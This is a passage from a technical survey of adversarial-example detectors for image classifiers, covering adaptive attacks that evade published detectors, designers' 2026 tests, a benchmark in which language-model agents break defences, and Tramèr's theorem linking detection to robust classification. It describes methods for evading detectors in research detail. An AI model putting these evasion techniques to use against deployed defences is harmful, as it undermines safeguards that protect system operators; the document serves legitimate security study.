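Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, which was not among the ten detectors, in a separate paper. As the comparison with Modular Robust Redundancy showed, MagNet stopped about 1% of the attacks, and attacks had to change the input 37% more to succeed. The attacker did not know MagNet's parameters, so keeping the trained autoencoders secret gave little protection.

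### A logit test that two groups broke

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) presented a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits shift. Noise tends to push ordinary adversarial inputs back towards their true class. The paper reported detecting 99% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 with 1% false positives.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested this detector on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels. They compared an attack that ignores the detector with two designed to evade it. One of these two, suggested by the detector's designers, searches for changes that still fool the network after noise is added. The other, devised by Hosseini and colleagues, makes the logits resemble those of clean images from the target class, both with and without noise. The table gives detection rates at 5% false positives.

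| Noise strength | Unaware attack | Designers' informed attack | Imitating clean logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Against the attack that imitates clean logits, the detector flagged fewer adversarial inputs than clean ones. It would seem to keep much of its value if judged only by the designers' informed attack.

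Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on these imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. A further attack aimed at this detector cut the detection rate to 1.7%. Even a detector they retrained repeatedly against fresh attacks caught only 2.9%. They conclude that logits are not a reliable way to tell clean and adversarial inputs apart.

Tramèr and colleagues independently reached a similar result, using the designers' released code and a larger network. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at this budget. A first attack reduced it to 17%, and an improved attack reduced it to zero.

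Their explanation applies to many other detectors. PGD usually produces inputs with unusually high confidence, while Carlini-Wagner inputs often lie unusually close to a decision boundary. Both are easy to detect, but an attacker doesn't have to choose either extreme. An input can have the confidence and noise resistance of an ordinary clean image and still be misclassified.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

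By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and got past all of them without needing new techniques. The designers' own tests had failed because of how they applied existing techniques. The designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) proposes a detector that tries to catch inputs too near a decision boundary or too far from one. It flags an image as too near if noise changes the prediction too much, and as too far if an attack on it takes too many steps.

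The designers' own adaptive attack added four loss terms together, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four. The designers' PGD code also left out the step of taking the gradient's sign, which made the attack much weaker. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for inputs at an intermediate distance from the decision boundary. Their attack cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

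Another of the thirteen defences held up better. It used a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class. Its designers had tested it with an attack whose objective had the same flaw as the one in the stop-sign example. At a 5% false-positive rate, correcting the objective reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. More steps and restarts reduced it by only another percentage point, so the lower figures are probably close to the true robust accuracy. This partial success is weak evidence for unsupervised detection because the detectors had been trained on attacks.

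*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) addresses the problem of misleading a classifier and evading its detector at the same time. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe one form of the attack as alternating between these two goals, which removes the need for a fixed weight between them. They consider this form a stronger test than adding a detector term to the objective.

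### Detector-aware tests in 2026

Recent designers know this history, and several test their detectors against attacks that target those detectors specifically. Even in the designers' own tests, the results are mixed.

In June, Zhou and colleagues reported an attack designed to mislead the classifier while keeping USAD's batch statistics normal. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4 brightness levels, and every image in a batch was adversarial.

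| Share of batches flagged | Unaware, 10 images | Informed, 10 images | Informed, 20 images | Informed, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread alone | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Stability under noise alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD, both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

These are the best results of the year against an informed attacker. Batch tests have also improved a lot since 2017, when Carlini and Wagner found that a test based on maximum mean discrepancy missed an attack made without knowledge of the test in a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

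Still, it is odd that the combined test holds up so much better than either part. The parts may complement each other, as Zhou and colleagues intended, but the combined score may also be harder to optimise, in which case the 81.8% partly reflects a poor search by the attacker. One of the parts assumes that adversarial inputs are less stable under noise, an assumption that had already failed for two single-image detectors. An informed attacker could also make only some of the images in a batch adversarial, which the test did not allow for.

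**GeoDetect.** Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect in July on models that match images with text. Their attacker knew GeoDetect's score but not which clean images the detector would use for comparison. The table shows AUC on the Flickr30k image set for attacks that alter only the image.

| Victim model | Nearest neighbours, unaware | Nearest neighbours, informed | LID, unaware | LID, informed |
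|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The paper describes GeoDetect as robust in this setting. That claim is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score, which was close to chance on two of the four models. LID did better, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95 on the other image set, COCO. But with the CLIP transformer on Flickr30k, it usually gave clean images more suspicious scores than adversarial ones.

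The informed attack appears to have been weak. In five of the 20 comparisons for LID, AUC was higher against the informed attacker than against the unaware one. With ALBEF on Flickr30k, for example, it rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for an attack on the layers that merge image and text. An informed attacker can always use the unaware attack, so knowing more should never make an attack easier to detect. The researchers used smaller comparison batches in some of the informed tests, which may explain part of the rise. They also fixed the weight of the detector term at 0.1, and other weights might have made the attack stronger.

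**Signature-guided verification.** *Learning to Verify*, from November, keeps the victim model fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to check the victim's labels. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives that label too low a probability. The verifier trains on adversarial inputs designed to mislead both networks, so the method is supervised.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to reject about 5% of clean images. Each attack targeted the detector it was tested against.

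| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, PGD (L-infinity) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Highest class probability, PGD | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, PGD | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

The verifier is clearly better than the simple scores, although it still accepted more than half of the PGD attacks. Most of its advantage comes from training on attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing that training raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. The "signatures" in the paper's title, patterns of normal activations that guide the training, made the verifier more accurate on clean images but slightly worse at detecting attacks.

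The L2 results partly reflect a larger budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels gives an L2 distance of 1.7, whereas the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. STL-10 images have nine times as many values at full size, so the same L2 budget allows less change per value, which may be why the verifier caught more of the L2 attacks on STL-10.

Three L-infinity attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on CIFAR-10, between 57.1% and 57.5%. This makes it less likely that the attacks stopped searching too early. But all three used gradients to attack the same verifier, so they could share a weakness.

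The designers ran all of these 2026 tests themselves, and none of the three papers reports an independent replication. Independent tests would be much stronger evidence, because they have often overturned designers' results. Until such tests are done, the detection rates are best read as upper limits.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them for each defence. AutoAttack's designers had tested their automated attack on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also doesn't apply directly to many detectors.

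*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents can break published defences. An agent receives a defence's code and must produce altered images within a fixed budget. The benchmark includes defences that detect attacks as well as ones that try to classify correctly.

The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise-like defences, which people had rewritten to be easy to study, but 37% of the defences in real research code. Claude Opus 4, the stronger of the two models in the abstract, broke 79% and 30% respectively. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercise-like defences but only 13% of those in real code.

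Carlini, Rando and colleagues explain these percentages in an earlier preprint (2025). The benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. For a simple summary, they count a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half of what it achieves on clean images. This is a looser standard than the near-total failure found in the 2017 and 2020 studies.

The preprint's best agent on real code, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, broke 11 of the 51 implementations. In 20 of its 40 failures, it never got the defence to run in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Many failures were therefore due to awkward code and are only weak evidence that the defence itself is secure.

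The agents in the benchmark write a new attack for each defence, so their results are consistent with the claim that no fixed attack works against everything. But the results weaken the claim that people have to tailor the attacks. The best single agent broke 21% of the real defences in the March 2025 preprint and 30% in the version published that July. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so even the ensemble's 37% probably understates what agents could do at the end of 2026.

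Automation could also help defenders. In the preprint, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. At that price, designers could routinely have agents attack a new detector before publishing it, although a failed attack would still be only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### Attackers who know less

Designers of detectors can reasonably reply that many attackers may use standard tools without knowing that a detector is there, and that others may know only its general type. A detector that makes attacks harder can also be useful even if a determined expert can defeat it.

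The reply is strongest for attackers who are unaware of the detector, since some detectors catch most of their inputs. It is weaker for an attacker who knows the type of detector and can build a substitute. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST by giving the attacker and the defender different halves of the training data. Attacks made on the attacker's network worked on the defender's 98% of the time, both without a detector and with the extra class for adversarial inputs. The average change to the image was 5.1 without the detector and 5.3 with it.

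An attacker with full access to an undefended network needed a change of only 2.05. Nearly all the protection in this case came from hiding the classifier, which made the required change about 2.5 times as large. Adding a hidden detector increased it by only another 4%.

Secrecy was no better at protecting detectors that don't learn from attacks. The density score used 95% of the training data, and an attacker who built a copy from the other 5% needed no larger changes to succeed than an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. For the uncertainty score, 90% of attack inputs made on a substitute also worked on the original. Making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%.

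Tramèr and colleagues, however, write that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, and that the substitute must closely resemble the target. The two findings are compatible, because Carlini and Wagner's attacker could train a very similar network and make changes as large as necessary, whereas many tests limit the size of the changes. An attacker who must guess the network's design or keep the changes very small will probably do worse.

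How much the extra difficulty helps depends on whether the attacker faces it on every image or only once. If a detector forces the attacker to make larger changes, every image needs them, and a person may notice some. If it only requires expertise, the attacker can develop a method once and reuse it, or leave the work to an agent that charges a few dollars.

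## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection, which researchers had long treated as the easier task, has only a limited advantage over classification. Given unlimited computing time, a detector that withstands every attack within some perturbation budget could be used to correctly classify inputs attacked within half that budget.

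### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a complete system, a classifier with a detector, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε.

The share of clean images that meet both conditions is the system's robust accuracy with detection. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

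From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε, and its accuracy on clean images is no lower than the system's. It handles an input z in up to three steps:

1. Run the system on z. If the system accepts z, output its label.
2. If the system rejects z, search the points within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that point.
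3. If there is no such point, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust on a clean image x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The search in step 2 will find an accepted point, because the system accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of z. Any accepted point x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so it is at most ε from x. The system correctly labels everything it accepts within ε of x, so it labels x′ correctly. If the system accepts z in step 1, its label is correct for the same reason.

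Suppose a system is robust at 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a stop sign has a pixel of brightness 100. An attacker with a budget of 4 levels raises this pixel to 104, and the system rejects the image. The new classifier then searches images in which every pixel is within 4 levels of its received value, so this pixel lies between 100 and 108. The original value of 100 is just inside this range, and nothing in the range is more than 8 levels from it. Any image the system accepts in this search is therefore within 8 levels of the original sign, so the system must label it "stop".

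Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### What the theorem leaves open

The search may be too slow to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, it has up to nine possible settings, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient search might find an accepted image much sooner, but with a deep network it isn't guaranteed to. A good detector therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier.

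Tramèr argues that even an impractically slow classifier with record robustness would be surprising, because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but fails on new ones. His construction needs no extra data, since all the additional computation happens after training. He accepts that nobody knows whether extra computation could make up for missing data.

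*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that, under its definitions, detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where an input has many valid answers. A later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), shows that on certain generative tasks a defender who computes more after seeing the input can beat every defender who publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on tasks constructed for it and on several cryptographic assumptions, so it gives little evidence about whether extra computation would help to classify photographs.

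The factor of two also leaves detectors an advantage. In Tramèr's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without external data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4 levels. RobustBench lists the strongest such classifiers from the same work at about 64% at 8 levels. A system with a detector could therefore score 79% at 8 levels, about 15 points more than the classifier alone, without implying a breakthrough in robust classification.

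Finally, the proof only works for distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never more than the total distance of going through a third. The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances satisfy it, but the size of an adversarial patch does not, because covering two small patches in opposite corners takes one large patch.

### From a robust classifier to a detector

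Tramèr also proves the reverse, by building a system from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The system accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to z, and the system accepts z with the wrong label. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give the midpoint the wrong label, because the system accepted z, and the right label, because the classifier is robust on x. Both cannot be true, so the attack fails.

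This construction works only if such a midpoint exists, and it needs an equally exhaustive search. It also lowers clean accuracy, because the system rejects clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary. If a classifier labels 88% of clean images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 79% at ε/2, the resulting system accepts and correctly labels only 79% of clean images.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested an approximate version on CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier adversarially and rejected any input whose label PGD could change within a quarter of the attack budget. At a budget of 8 levels, rejection raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 63.4%. The size of the gain is uncertain because another comparison of attacks in the paper gives 45.8% for an adversarially trained model with rejection.

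### Auditing fourteen detectors

The theorem provides a quick check on published results. If a detector's scores imply a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or the scores are too high. Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used a cautious lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − clean error − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

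One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% at an L2 budget of 4. These rates add up to 44%, which implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best known classifier had a robust accuracy of 10%.

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied robust accuracy above the state of the art. The table shows the detectors from earlier comparisons.

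| Detector and dataset | Detector's budget | Robust accuracy implied at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC, CIFAR-10 | 4 levels | 96% | 85% |
| NIC, ImageNet | 2 levels | 68% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
| Density and uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Logit test with noise, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 66% | 79% |

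Tramèr's count of 12 in 14 is not an estimate for the whole field, because he chose detectors whose results he could convert, which excluded papers that report only AUC. He also read the results as claims about the worst case, although most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. Claiming only to catch attackers who don't know about the detector does not amount to claiming a breakthrough.

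Passing the check is weak evidence in a detector's favour. The logit test passed, even though two groups had already broken it.

### The same comparison with today's classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since 2021, so a detector's results must now be stronger before they count as implausible. The CIFAR-10 leader in the table comes from RobustBench and the other three from Bunzel.

| Dataset and attack budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Detector budget to compare |
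|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 73.7% | 93.7% | 16 levels |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | L2 of 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 44.8% | 75.1% | 16 levels |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8 levels |

The last three figures may be slightly high. They come from AutoAttack alone, and all three models use MeanSparse, a modification that lost about two points on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack.

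Some of the old detection results still look too good. The Mahalanobis detector's implied accuracy of 81% at an attack budget of 10 brightness levels exceeds the best current score at the easier budget of 8. NIC's implied 96% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the leading robust classifier's accuracy with no attack. NIC's ImageNet result no longer stands out, because it implies 68% at one level and the current leader reaches 62.1% at four.

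Most CIFAR-10 detectors use a budget of 8 levels, so they should be compared with classifiers at 4 levels, which RobustBench does not rank. The top-ranked classifier's score at 4 levels must lie between 73.7% and 93.7%. If halving the budget still adds 10 to 15 points, its score is probably in the mid-80s.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports results in this region. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, its detector raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 55.9% to 83.1%, and of another from 6.8% to 77.4%. The second result is more surprising because the detector would have to provide nearly all the robustness. The measure counts flagged attacks as successes but appears to leave out wrongly rejected clean images, so the figure for Tramèr's check would be lower. *Learning to Verify* does not raise the same suspicion, because its verifier accepted 57% of successful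 PGD attacks at 8 levels.

### Detectors with proofs

For certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, published results closely match the theorem's factor of two. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and co-authors. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4 levels and 33% at 8, while the detector had 37% at 8 levels and 32% at 16. Certification lowers accuracy on clean inputs. RobustBench lists a certified classifier with 32.2% provable robust accuracy at 8 levels but only 44.7% clean accuracy.

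*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certified detector as one that flags every input whose alteration stays within the budget and changes the classifier's answer, however the attacker made it. The guarantee is one-sided, because the detector may also flag clean inputs. An earlier framework, CTT, instead guarantees that everything it flags is adversarial, but it can miss attacks.

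The proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast its outputs can change. If an input moves by an L2 distance d, the vector of logits moves by at most L · d. Let q be the lead of the top logit over the runner-up. To change the label, an attack must first use up the clean image's lead and then build a new one for the wrong class, so

q(clean) + q(adversarial) ≤ √2 · L · ε

With L = 1 and a budget of 0.3, the right side is 0.42. If "stop" leads by 0.30 on the clean sign, an attacker can give "yield" a lead of at most 0.12. The detector has no access to the clean lead, so for a full guarantee it has to flag every input with a lead of 0.42 or less, including this clean stop sign. A threshold of 0.21 is enough if the guarantee only has to cover clean images that the detector would accept, which is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's result.

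For most networks nobody can compute a useful value of L, but SortNet is designed so that L is 1. With the full guarantee on CIFAR-10, it flags 22% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 59% at 0.3, 86% at 0.5 and all of them at 1.0. All of these budgets are modest. An L2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than half a brightness level, and a change of 1.0 alters it by less than five. Zhang and colleagues report lower rates, from 10.5% to 95%, for a test that also uses the lead on the clean original. They acknowledge that a system in use does not have that original, so an operator could not apply the test directly.

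For ordinary pretrained networks, they estimate L separately for each input. The simpler of their two detectors runs a ten-step attack within the budget on the input z, which produces z′, and sets

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

Here q(z′) is the lead that z's label still has after this attack, and it is negative if another label has overtaken z's label. The detector flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. The right side equals q(z) − q(z′), so the rule reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. This means the detector flags an input if the defender's own attack can change its label.

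A perfect search would catch every attack within the budget, because the clean original lies within that distance and has a different label. It would also reject every clean image that an attacker could alter successfully, so fragile networks get high false positive rates:

| L2 budget | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
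| 0.5 | 92.7% | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | not given | 54.8% | 25.0% |

The detector caught at least 97% of attacks in all these tests, but the proof covers only 76% to 83% of them on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 59% on ImageNet. An operator cannot tell whether the proof covers a particular input, because its condition depends on the original input, which the operator does not see. In the designers' adaptive test, at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet got past both the classifier and this detector.

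This detector needs no adversarial inputs for training, because it has no training stage and works with ordinary networks. However, it must attack every input, which takes about 0.19 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. Adversarial training of the victim model makes the approach more usable, cutting the more elaborate detector's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 32.2% at a budget of 0.5. The system as a whole then depends on adversarial inputs.

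Tramèr's check is a reason to be cautious about the ImageNet results. The pretrained ViT-B/16 classifies about 81% of clean photographs correctly. Subtracting 25 points for false positives and 2 for missed attacks leaves 54% at an L2 budget of 1.0, which implies a classifier with 54% robust accuracy at 0.5. That matches the adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison, although this network had no robustness training. The ten-step search may be missing label changes that a stronger attack would find, in which case the true false positive rate is higher.
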